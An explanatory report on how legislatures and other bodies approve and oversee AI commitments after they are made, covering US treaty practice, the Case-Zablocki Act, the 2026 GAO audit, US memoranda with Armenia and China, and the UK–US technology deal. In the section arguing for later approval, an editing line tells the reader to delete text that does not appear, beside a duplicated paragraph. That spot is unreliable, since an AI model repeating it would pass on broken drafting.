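# Approving and overseeing frontier AI commitments after they are made

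## What it means to approve a commitment after it is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A commitment is any undertaking by a government or AI developer about its future conduct involving this technology, whether or not the law can enforce it. For example, two governments might agree to share research, or a company might say it will test each new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the tests go badly. Usually a president, minister or chief executive makes the commitment first, and those responsible for overseeing that person later vote on it or are simply told about it.

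An outside body is any body other than the one that made the commitment, such as a parliament, a court, a regulator, an attorney general's office or an independent audit firm. Later approval, which lawyers also call ex post ratification, is when an outside body decides on a commitment that someone has already made. Pre-approval is a rule that a commitment or action may not take effect until an outside body has agreed.

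Later approval and pre-approval can overlap, which causes much confusion. If a president signs a treaty that cannot take effect until the Senate votes, the vote counts as both later approval and pre-approval, because it comes after the signature but before the treaty is in force. A memorandum that takes effect on signature and has a committee hearing three months later receives only later review. It helps to ask whether a review comes after the signature, the start date, or an act that nobody can undo.

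### Approval, ratification, scrutiny and compliance

The US president ratifies treaties, though news reports often say the Senate does. Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, explains in *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* that two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president may ratify, and that the president can still decline after they consent.

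Ratification itself is an act between states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general rulebook for treaties, defines it as the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to a treaty's binding force. Parliaments do not appear in that definition. The convention even lets a signature alone bind a state, if the negotiating states agreed that it would, so a country can owe obligations abroad before its legislature has opened the document. (The United States signed the convention in 1970 and never ratified it. Still, as Mulligan (2018) notes in *International Law and Agreements*, American courts and the executive branch generally accept it as a guide to customary law on many matters.)

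A legislature can also examine a commitment without any power to decide on it. A committee takes evidence, questions a minister and publishes a report, but the commitment stands regardless. Notification is weaker still, since it only informs the legislature. In a UK House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), Lord German responded to the government's promise to give Parliament "appropriate and timely information" about non-binding deals by saying, "Information is not scrutiny." Nixon (2026) makes the same distinction for the United States in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. A US statute requires the executive to report its agreements to Congress but does not require anyone's consent.

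Checking compliance means finding out whether a party did what it committed to do, and it is separate from approval. It can go well or badly regardless of how the approval went. A parliament may approve a treaty by a huge majority and never learn whether the other side kept it. An auditor may verify that a company kept each of its promises without having had any say over them.

### Which commitments reach a legislature

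The legal form of a commitment largely determines whose approval is sought. In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between states, but American usage reserves the word for agreements that go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that treaties in this narrow sense account for less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. The rest are executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without the Senate's consent. Their authority comes from a statute, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. Those that rest on the president's powers alone are called sole executive agreements.

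Non-binding instruments, often titled memoranda, have political but not legal force. Presidents claim the power to make them without authorisation from Congress, but the Constitution does not name a source for that power, and the Supreme Court has never addressed the question. These instruments still matter. They can set out the expected terms of a later binding agreement, and Nixon cites three legal scholars who found that most of the consequential international agreements of three recent presidencies were non-binding.

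Legislatures have even less of a role in company pledges. The best-known kind of pledge is the safety framework, in which a company publishes the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. A company can publish or rewrite its framework without a parliament's permission, unless a statute or contract requires otherwise.

The maker of a commitment usually chooses its form, which causes much of the trouble. Rynearson points out that the Senate receives only the agreements that the president chooses to designate as treaties. He recalls a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted one particular agreement. Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords committee that reviews treaties, similarly complained in the 2026 debate that in Britain an agreement's form triggers scrutiny, whatever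 its substance, and that the government can often choose the form.

An executive agreement can stand even when legislators think the executive chose wrongly. On 28 March 2023 the United States and Japan concluded a sole executive agreement on critical minerals, which stood despite objections from both parties in Congress. According to *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Democrats said the administration had no authority to enter free trade agreements unilaterally, and Republicans worried that the next administration could ignore the deal or back out of it.

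### Permission beforehand and approval afterwards

When Congress takes part in an executive agreement, it can act before or after the president negotiates it. In an ex ante agreement, a statute authorises the president in advance to negotiate and conclude the deal. In an ex post agreement, the president negotiates and signs the deal, then asks both houses to approve it. The United States–Mexico–Canada trade agreement was an ex post agreement, as *The Fate of the Exclusive Treaty Power* (2022) notes. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes laws that combine the two methods by authorising the president in advance to negotiate and sign, but still requiring a vote of Congress before the agreement enters into force.

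In *Presidential Power over International Law*, Hathaway (2009) argues that in American practice, approval in advance is a much looser check than approval after a commitment is made. Agreements approved in advance (ex ante) made up roughly 80 percent of US international legal commitments when she wrote. Many rested on vague, open-ended statutes, and Congress usually played no further part after passing them. The Foreign Assistance Act, for example, lets the president supply military aid "on such terms and conditions as he may determine". Some statutes are tighter. The CLOUD Act, on sharing data with foreign governments, permits agreements only with countries that robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. But it is hard for Congress to take back a loose grant of authority, because the president can veto the repeal.

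A legislature that votes in advance approves a category of agreements that nobody has yet written, whereas one that votes afterwards considers an actual text. A statute telling a minister to "cooperate with allies on AI safety" would count as authorisation, but it would specify almost nothing about what the minister might sign. Full pre-approval, in which a particular commitment is held until the outside body has agreed to it, is a stronger check than either a loose statute or a late report.

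### Four questions for judging a review

Any arrangement for reviewing commitments, from a Senate vote to a company's outside audit, can be weak in several places. A reader can find most of these weaknesses by asking four questions.

*Does the outside body see the full commitment in time?* Hathaway found that Congress and the public often learned of executive agreements months after the agreements took effect. Seeing the full commitment matters as much as seeing it in time. A company might publish its danger thresholds but withhold the test results that show whether a model has crossed them, and the reviewer would then lack the facts needed to judge the commitment.

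The default rule determines what happens if the outside body does nothing. Legislatures are busy and don't act on most things, so this rule probably decides more cases than any debate does. In the US, a treaty makes no progress if the Senate does nothing. GPO's *Treaties*, a guide to Senate procedure, explains that a treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate acts or the treaty goes back to the executive, and that some of those that went back dated from as early as 1910. In Britain, by contrast, the government lays a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it unless one of them objects, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty*, a guide to procedure.

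Under American report-and-wait laws, the executive must submit a decision to Congress and wait a fixed time before acting on it. These laws differ in what happens if Congress does not act. Some let the decision take effect unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Others block the decision until Congress passes a law approving it. The same label therefore covers laws that favor a decision's supporters and laws that favor its opponents.

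Approving bodies differ in whether they can change or stop a commitment, and in how hard it is to do so. The US Senate can attach conditions to its consent to a treaty, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. The Senate went further with the Jay Treaty in the 1790s, insisting on the suspension of an article that let Britain restrict American trade in the British West Indies. Britain ratified the treaty without objecting to the change. Only one other government had to agree in that case, and a text with forty signatories would be far harder to reopen. The weakest bodies may only have the power to ask the executive to reconsider.

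*Can it check compliance and punish a breach?* The Congressional Research Service lists the tools Congress has used: regular audits, periodic certification that legal requirements are still met, withholding of funds, and sunset clauses that end an authority unless Congress renews it. These tools do not guarantee compliance. Hathaway cites Lucius Wilmerding's history of congressional spending powers from the Founding to the New Deal, which concluded that Congress had never had a practical way to find out afterwards whether the executive had respected its financial limits. If an instrument is non-binding, there may be no legal breach to punish, which leaves embarrassment as the only penalty.

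### The case for deciding later

The usual argument against a compulsory vote begins with speed. Baroness Chapman, the minister who answered the 2026 Lords debate, said that Britain's light procedure lets the government speak with one voice and act quickly, and that a compulsory vote in favour of each treaty would limit its room to negotiate. Hathaway had answered a similar claim about the United States. She wrote that international agreements do not usually need the quick decisions that a military crisis does, and that in a real emergency a president can make an interim agreement, after which there is no excuse for acting alone. The speed argument has more force for AI than for, say, an air transport agreement, since developers may replace a model within months. But an interim agreement seems a good answer there too, because a government could sign one immediately, with an end date, and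 bring the permanent version to a vote.

Later approval also lets negotiators bargain in private, where they trade concessions more easily. Consultation during negotiations has a poor history. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate to consult it about proposed treaties with the Southern Indians. Observers reported that the visit so frustrated him that he vowed never to return in person to discuss a treaty.

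However, privacy can prevent outsiders from raising problems before an agreement is final. In 2007 the United States and China signed a food safety agreement that became public and took effect the same day. Consumer organisations then complained that it left out products with a record of safety violations, such as apple juice. Hathaway does not claim that they were right, only that they had no forum in which to raise the matter while the negotiators could still change the text.

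Needing approval at home can also help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a government free to concede may end up conceding, because its partners know that it can. The political scientist Robert Putnam developed the idea into a "two-level game", in which a negotiator bargains abroad and at home at once. During the Panama Canal negotiations, President Carter warned his counterpart, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger the Senate's consent. Hathaway concedes that the effect has limits, since other countries will not waste time on a president who cannot deliver, and a negotiator who misjudges the legislature comes home without an agreement. A later vote therefore helps the negotiator only if approval is neither assured nor very unlikely.

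Legislators who vote after a commitment is made can also judge its finished wording instead of guessing what a negotiator might bring back. I would call this the best argument for later approval if the vote always came early enough.

Correction: my drafting notes slipped into the text above. Delete everything from "Then there is the finished text" up to this line. The section continues:

Legislators who vote after a commitment is made can also judge its actual wording instead of guessing what a negotiator might bring back. This may be the best argument for later approval, provided that the vote is on the commitment itself. Governments sometimes offer a vote on the domestic laws that carry out a treaty instead. Goldsmith objects that the policy is locked in by then, and that these laws often cover only part of the treaty, while some treaties need no such laws.

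### The case against

Refusing to approve a deal becomes harder once others rely on it, and some legal constraints begin at signature. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose as long as it has not made clear that it will not join. States may also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Once the treaty binds them, they cannot use their own domestic law to justify breaking it.

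According to Hathaway, a legislature that dislikes a binding agreement but can oppose it only through its budget is in an "untenable" position. It can refuse the money and put the country in breach of international law, or it can pay and give up its own judgment about spending.

Defenders of later approval can reply that the problem is the timing of the vote. If the vote falls between signature and entry into force, the other side knows that the deal is still conditional and can plan accordingly. A vote may also make the commitment last longer, because a new president is likely to be more cautious about abandoning an agreement that Congress approved. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without such a vote. The United States left in November 2020, and President Biden signed an order to rejoin on his first day in office, in January 2021. One case is weak evidence, but it fits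 Hathaway's argument. The reply fails, though, for any commitment that takes effect on signature, as many memoranda and nearly all company pledges do.

Later disapproval may not fully reverse an AI release, a difficulty that trade agreements mostly lack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off if a regulator later objects, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot switch the model off, because anyone may have copied the weights and a later vote cannot recall those copies.

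Supporters of later review can fairly answer that most commitments are not releases. If a developer promises to publish test results or admit an auditor, little is lost when an outside body examines the promise six months later and demands a better one. Supporters can add that pre-approval causes delays and requires an approving body with enough expertise to judge what it is approving. But a release of weights can be refused only if someone decides before it happens, or if a waiting period gives them enough time to decide.

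## AI memoranda with other governments and the US Congress

The United States and Armenia signed a memorandum about AI on 8 August 2025, and it took effect the same day. President Trump and Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan were meeting in Washington at a summit on peace between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The memorandum is modest and neither government tried to hide it, so it is a fair example of what Congress receives when the disclosure law works.

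### The Armenia memorandum

Pashinyan's office released the wording, and Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S* reproduces it in full. The two governments intend to build secure semiconductor supply chains, encourage private investment in Armenia's chip industry and set up research partnerships. They also intend to strengthen export controls on AI and prevent the "diversion" of AI resources, which presumably means advanced chips ending up with buyers the US government has not approved. Armenia's main gain is a promise to work towards a better status for it under US export controls, which would make it easier for Armenian companies to buy advanced chips.

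The text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. It commits no money, and each side pays its own costs. It runs for a year, and the two governments expect to continue it for three more periods unless one of them gives 60 days' written notice.

The State Department made the memorandum public fairly soon, releasing it on 29 August with the other finalised summit documents in a media note, *United States Publishes Documents from Historic Armenia and Azerbaijan Meeting* (2025). It reported the memorandum to Congress on 30 September, 53 days after cooperation under it officially began. This met the deadline in the Case-Zablocki Act, which requires the executive to tell Congress about its international agreements.

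The act requires such a report to include the instrument's text and a detailed description of its legal authority. For non-binding instruments, the department uses a stock paragraph as the description, asserting that the president may represent the nation abroad and decide "the form and manner in which the Executive engages in diplomacy". The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examined the statements of legal authority published up to July 2026 and found that every one for a non-binding instrument relied solely on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers.

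A member of Congress would learn nothing about Armenia from that paragraph. A useful statement would explain, for instance, which export-control statute lets the administration raise a country's status and whether doing so requires new rules. The act requires this kind of detail from officials, who must cite the specific section they rely on and, if they rely on Article II, explain why.

Once they received the memorandum, members of Congress who disliked it could hold a hearing, question the Secretary of State, or pass a law on chip exports. The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee could also demand any implementing arrangements, which the State Department must hand over within 30 days. Department officials told auditors that nobody made such a demand between October 2023 and March 2025. None of these options would have suspended the memorandum, and the president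 could have vetoed a new law.

According to Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, the US administration reportedly approved an export licence on 19 November 2025 for Nvidia AI chips bound for an Armenian data centre. The approval came seven weeks after Congress received the report, and it was the sort of result the memorandum's text pointed towards. But a licence is a separate legal decision, and nothing public shows that the memorandum caused it. In a May 2026 document published by Armenia's Foreign Ministry (2026), the two governments welcomed the memorandum. The memorandum could then continue into a second year without any decision by Congress.

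### How the Case-Zablocki Act works

A Senate investigation that began in 1969 uncovered military aid and base agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. Senator Clifford Case responded with a bill requiring the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. Congress passed it in 1972 as the Case Act. The act became more important in the 1980s, when the Supreme Court struck down laws that let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that reporting was then Congress's next-best means of oversight.

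The original act covered only binding agreements. In a 2020 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Hathaway and two other law professors, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, showed that the department often reported these late and with perfunctory legal justifications. In a separate article, they described how presidents increasingly used non-binding deals. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026), Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, credits both articles with prompting Congress to act again.

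Another reason for the change, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* (2022), was that the executive had sometimes refused to give the committee the final text of non-binding deals with foreign governments. Congress amended the act in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

The reporting requirements cover a non-binding instrument if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. To judge significance, the State Department's regulation lists factors such as the instrument's importance to relations with another country, its effect on the rights of people in the United States, and congressional or public interest.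 The ranking member is the committee's senior member from the minority party, so the president's allies cannot block a request merely by controlling the chamber. In April 2025, the Senate committee's ranking member used this power to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador would detain people removed from the United States, and the department included the text in its May report.

For a covered instrument, the timetable runs as follows.

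| Step | Deadline | The Armenia memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that made the deal sends the text to the State Department | 15 days after signing | Due 23 August 2025 |
| The department reports the signing to Congress | Monthly, for the previous month | Reported 30 September 2025 |
| The department reports that the deal has taken effect | Monthly, for the previous month | Due in the same month, as it took effect on signature |
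| The department publishes the text and legal authority | 120 days after the deal takes effect | Due 6 December 2025; text public on 29 August |

Congress added the report at signing so that it would hear about agreements before they bound the country. That works when governments sign a binding agreement in March and bring it into force in October. For a memorandum like Armenia's, both reports fall due together, so neither gives Congress advance notice. The committee seems to have recognised this limit. It called the act "only the starting point" and said that officials should talk to it well before anyone signs.

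The act doesn't cover non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The committee accepted this exemption, which the executive branch had urged, to get the amendments passed. According to the Cato Institute, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway call it "a major gap", and the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to their lawsuit for records. Many of those may be routine, and the count doesn't show how many would have met the test of significance. Still, officials negotiating about military AI can keep a non-binding deal out of the reports by making it under one of these authorities.

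A separate set of exemptions covers agreements that the department must report to Congress but need not post online. These include documents with classified information, agreements on certain military matters such as exercises and logistics, and the terms of some foreign aid.

### What the auditors found in 2026

The 2022 amendments also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to check compliance every three years for nine years. Its first audit, *International Commitments* (2026), came out on 23 June 2026 and covered October 2023 to March 2025.

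The department reported 311 agreements and instruments in those 18 months, of which Hollis counts 88 as non-binding. It reported 90 of the 311 (29%) late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. In one case, officials concluded an agreement on 4 November 2024 and Congress heard about it at the end of March 2025, almost five months later.

To check publication, the auditors drew a sample of 156 agreements and excluded those the department did not have to publish. From the rest, they estimated that the department had posted the text and legal authority for 86 percent of agreements, but for only 53 percent within 120 days. It posted 78 percent of non-binding instruments on time, compared with 38 percent of binding agreements. This is mildly good news for AI memoranda, most of which are likely to be non-binding. Posted memoranda are still hard to find, because the department spreads texts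 and legal authorities over four webpages and readers cannot search across them by country or subject.

Officials blamed many of the delays on slow post, translation, staff turnover and arguments over whether an instrument was reportable. I see no reason to doubt these explanations, and the audit contains no allegation that anyone hid an agreement.

But the auditors did not search independently for unreported agreements, so the figure of nearly a third leaves out any deal that never reached Congress. GAO also found weak safeguards against such omissions. Each month the department asks agencies to reply if they have a non-binding instrument to report, so an agency that doesn't reply may have made no deals or may not have checked. By May 2026 the department had not set up the channel that the amendments required for its staff to report suspected breaches.

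GAO made seven recommendations. It asked the department to:

- track when agencies submit their agreements;
- assess those records periodically and improve timeliness where needed;
- ask agencies for the legal authority behind each non-binding instrument;
- create the missing channel for reporting breaches;
- have agencies confirm periodically that they have submitted everything;
- write down its procedures for publishing on time;
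- make its webpages easier to search.

The department accepted five recommendations and resisted two. It called periodic confirmation unreasonable, objecting that to "attest" has legal significance and that the statute does not require it. GAO changed "attest" to "confirm" and suggested that once a year would be enough. The department also said it already had written publishing procedures, but GAO found only a revised regulation that restated the deadline. GAO's argument about confirmation is more persuasive, because a yearly email is a small burden and without one the department cannot know whether its list is complete.

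### Missing agreements and the Lawfare lawsuit

Hollis argues that reporting has worsened since the audit period ended in March 2025. He cites a lawsuit by the Lawfare Institute, which publishes the legal journal *Lawfare*. The institute alleges that the administration failed to post, or explain the legal basis for, agreements on deporting foreign nationals to Latin America, on economic and defence partnerships in the Middle East, and on trade with allies. Hollis's article appeared in *Lawfare*, so it isn't independent support for the allegations. The next audit should provide better evidence of whether reporting has worsened.

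The suit survived its first challenge on 31 August 2026, when a federal district court in Washington rejected most of the department's grounds for dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service. Courts have often dismissed lawsuits over foreign policy decisions because the person suing could not show a personal injury. In this case, the judge accepted that a publisher suffers an injury when the government withholds information that a statute requires the government to make public. The court has not yet decided whether the department broke the law, and some other courts would also require proof that the missing information caused further harm.

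If the ruling stands, journalists and researchers could enforce the act's publication deadlines, which Congress has struggled to do for decades. A win would get them documents but leave the agreements in place. The ruling's reasoning depends on a duty to inform the public, so it would not obviously help anyone force the delivery of a confidential report to Congress.

### The US–China dialogue on "super intelligence"

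The most consequential AI understanding of 2026, between the US and China, may be the hardest to fit into this system. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

The US and Chinese governments issued separate accounts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange in November. The key sentences otherwise match almost word for word. The White House gave no start date for the incident channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify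 using the channel and what information each side would share, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned exchanges on testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents directly. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) adds that he did not say whether the channel was working.

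The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media described Xi's position more generally, with Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reporting that he urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase is too vague to interpret without a text. Disputes about AI chips and export controls remained open, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal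 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

No joint signed text appears to be public. Whether the executive must report the understanding depends largely on whether one exists, and the act treats the possibilities differently:

- If the two sides made a binding agreement, the department must report it, and if they made it orally, officials must put its substance in writing. This seems unlikely, since neither September statement mentions legal obligations.
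- If they settled a non-binding text, the department almost certainly has to report it. An AI incident channel between the two leading AI powers is plainly important to their relationship and of interest to Congress and the public.
- If they reached a non-binding understanding orally, the act may not apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duty to write down oral deals mentions only international agreements. A court might infer that Congress left out non-binding ones on purpose.

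The near-identical sentences in the two September statements suggest that negotiators agreed on some common wording. If so, that wording could count as a non-binding instrument, even if it is short. The Senate committee wrote in 2022 that an instrument's form should not determine its significance, and it urged officials to report in doubtful cases.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions could also fall under the defence carve-out. The carve-out depends on whose legal authorities a deal relies on, so a military subject alone does not trigger it. For example, the department has issued its stock Article II statement for another non-binding text, a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. But if the Pentagon carried out the understanding with China under its own authorities, the department could leave it out.

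It is unclear what Congress has been told. A report on anything the two governments finalised in September was due by the end of October, and one on Shenzhen would be due by the end of December. The public might have to wait until late January 2027 to see any September text, so an empty webpage before then is weak evidence that no text exists. Any of four members of Congress can bring a non-binding instrument under the act by writing to the Secretary of State, whether or not officials consider it significant. The letter need not name the instrument, and it would at least press the department to say whether a text exists.

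There is a persuasive case that little is at stake in an emergency line between governments, since they talk to each other all the time and the line is useful because it is quick and informal. The case is weaker for exchanges on testing models before release, depending on what American officials share. General advice on running tests would be harmless, but detailed results on an unreleased model's ability to break into computer systems might not be, and Congress could not retrieve them by holding a hearing later.

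### Withholding money or making the executive wait

Congress has tried before to punish late reporting, by barring spending on agreements that missed the deadline in fiscal years 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007. The Cato Institute argues that these bans had limited force because they ended as soon as the department sent Congress the agreement. It proposes an automatic limit on funds for any agreement reported late, which would stay in place until Congress voted to lift it, even if the agreement had since been submitted.

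Incentives are part of the problem. Hollis observes that officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for reporting them. An automatic cut-off would give them a reason to report, but it could also stop an aid project because a signed copy arrived late in the post. The foreign partner would then suffer for an American clerical error. A short grace period would remove most of that unfairness.

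The larger difficulty with AI memoranda is that Congress often has little leverage over them through funding. The Armenia memorandum commits no funds, and the department reported it on time anyway. A dialogue costs little beyond salaries and flights. A penalty for lateness also cannot apply to an understanding that officials never classify as reportable, so Congress would first need to extend the writing requirement to oral non-binding deals. That amendment would be short, and it would probably do more than any other proposal to bring the US–China understanding within the act.

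The Cato Institute also favours wider use of report-and-wait laws for international deals. These would address the weakness in the Armenia case, because members of Congress would read the memorandum before it took effect. A 30-day wait would have done no obvious harm to a plan for research partnerships and investment. But a compulsory delay could be dangerous if the two governments needed an incident channel during a crisis, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

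Presidents would probably resist a waiting period. The executive secured a carve-out from a law that only requires disclosure, and it would presumably fight harder against one that delays diplomacy. A non-binding memorandum also has no legal effect to postpone, so officials from both countries could start cooperating before they sign it. Congress could avoid this by letting diplomats sign freely but delaying particular actions, such as raising a country's export-control status or handing over test results on an unreleased model, until it has seen the terms.

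## The UK–US technology memorandum and Britain's treaty procedure

The British and American governments signed their Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The US government suspended it three months later. Parliament had no vote on either decision. Ministers also had no duty to send it the kind of report that Congress receives, because Britain has no equivalent of the US Case-Zablocki Act for non-binding instruments.

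### The deal and its trade condition

The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and its full text is in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. On AI, the two governments intend to run joint research programmes, give scientists access to computing power, and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. They also intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which could mean holding a conference, promising not to regulate, or something in between.

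The terms that matter most for frontier AI concern two government bodies that study advanced models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They are to work towards best practice in measuring models, improve understanding of what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff. The two countries had already signed a memorandum in 2024 on developing tests for advanced models, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes. The 2025 deal does not change existing agreements, so suspending it did not necessarily stop the testing work.

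The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the exit takes effect after 180 days. The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025, but it does not specify who decides what counts as progress. Ministers were to set up a working group within six months of the start date and review progress within twelve, but these deadlines were uncertain because the start date was.

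The US invoked the deal's link to trade in December 2025 and paused it. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, posted on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The Financial Times reported that American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods. On paper, at least, staff exchanges between two AI testing bodies now depended on settling a dispute about food standards. The US arguably did not need to give 180 days' notice, since the deal was conditional on trade from the beginning.

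The revival has been slow. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had tentatively restarted talks on civil nuclear technology and a fusion summit. Reuters, whose story CNA ran as *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*, could not immediately verify the report. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti, relaying the same report, added that the AI and quantum parts of the deal were not progressing.

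According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the revival was still only partial in late October. Technology companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, and some of those pledges had since collapsed. The two governments were stuck on Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2 percent levy on the revenue large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users.

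The tax and the online safety duties are both in statute, so ministers would need new legislation to repeal either. MPs could therefore end up voting on what Britain gives up to revive the deal without voting on the deal itself.

### What Parliament was able to ask

Members of both Houses can put written questions to ministers about any government policy, binding or not. On 16 December 2025, a member of the Lords asked what the reported suspension meant for cooperation on AI. In her reply of 2 January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026), Baroness Lloyd wrote that the government looked forward to "resuming work" with the US and mentioned progress on quantum research and fusion. She did not assess the effect on AI cooperation.

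Another question, on 6 January, concerned the deal's current legal status. According to Parallel Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied eight days later that it created no legally binding obligations and was "a political and policy-level understanding". His reply was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate on the day of signing, so Parliament could not tell from it whether the deal was operating.

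A select committee can go further by calling witnesses and publishing a report. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which examines treaties, opened an inquiry into the Economic Prosperity Deal in July 2025, even though that deal is also non-binding. The committee's list of current inquiries for 2026 includes none on the technology deal.

The committee did take evidence on such deals in general on 21 April 2026, during its inquiry *Trade in a turbulent world* (2026). Holger Hestermeyer, a professor of international law, explained that lawyers judge whether a document is binding by the parties' intention, as reflected in the text, rather than by its title. He found the recent American trade deals peculiar because they read like binding agreements except for a clause saying they are not. The technology deal is less troubling in this respect, since nearly every sentence in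 it records what the governments "intend" to do.

### What a treaty would have faced

If the two governments had put the same terms in a treaty subject to ratification, the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* would have required ministers to publish it and allow the usual 21 sitting days for either House to object. A sitting day is one when both Houses sit, and a minister can extend the period.

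What happens after a vote against the treaty depends on which House held it:

- If only the Lords objects, a minister can lay a statement explaining why the government should ratify anyway, and the government can then go ahead.
- If the Commons objects, the minister's statement starts another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again. The act lets ministers lay such a statement more than once, so the two sides can repeat the cycle. In theory the Commons could block a treaty indefinitely.

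In exceptional circumstances, a minister can certify that the government should ratify a treaty without meeting these requirements. According to UK Parliament's procedural notes, the act does not define these circumstances, and the only restriction is that a minister cannot use this exception if either House has already voted against the treaty.

Ministers who urgently need a binding agreement can already use this route to skip the wait, which weakens the claim that governments need memoranda to move quickly. The Lords committee has also been flexible. Lord Hannay, one of its members, said in the March 2026 debate on treaty scrutiny that the committee had accepted the need to apply Britain's "one-in, one-out" agreement with France immediately, without its usual procedures.

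If the technology deal had been laid before Parliament for 21 sitting days, as treaties are, the main effect would have been to make ministers explain it. They would have had to provide an explanatory memorandum, and the committee could have asked who would judge progress on trade and what would happen to AI cooperation if the US was dissatisfied. The condition was in the published text, but no procedure required a minister to defend it.

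A treaty might not have made the cooperation more reliable, though. Sam Lowe, a trade consultant who gave evidence alongside Hestermeyer, pointed out that the US had raised tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite its binding trade agreement with them. Hestermeyer was not sure that the current US administration treats binding and non-binding deals differently.

### A power the Commons has never used

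The Commons has never used its power to delay a treaty. The committee's then chair confirmed this in September 2025 (Goldsmith (2025), in *Treaty scrutiny*), and Lord Fox called it a "never-used power" in the March 2026 debate. The Lords has voted against a treaty once, in January 2024, over the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda.

The Rwanda plan shows how the form of an agreement affects Parliament's say over it. The government first made the arrangement as a memorandum, which Parliament had no formal opportunity to reject. The committee objected to that choice, and the government later signed a treaty with Rwanda on the same policy. The treaty went before both Houses, and the Lords voted against it.

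The Commons' record is harder to interpret. A government normally has a majority there, so it would rarely lose a vote on a treaty even if MPs voted often. Governments' refusals to allow a debate are more worrying, because without one MPs cannot pass a resolution delaying ratification. In May 2024 the Conservative government refused a substantive debate on joining a Pacific trade agreement, according to The Press and Journal. The Labour government later refused one on its agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands.

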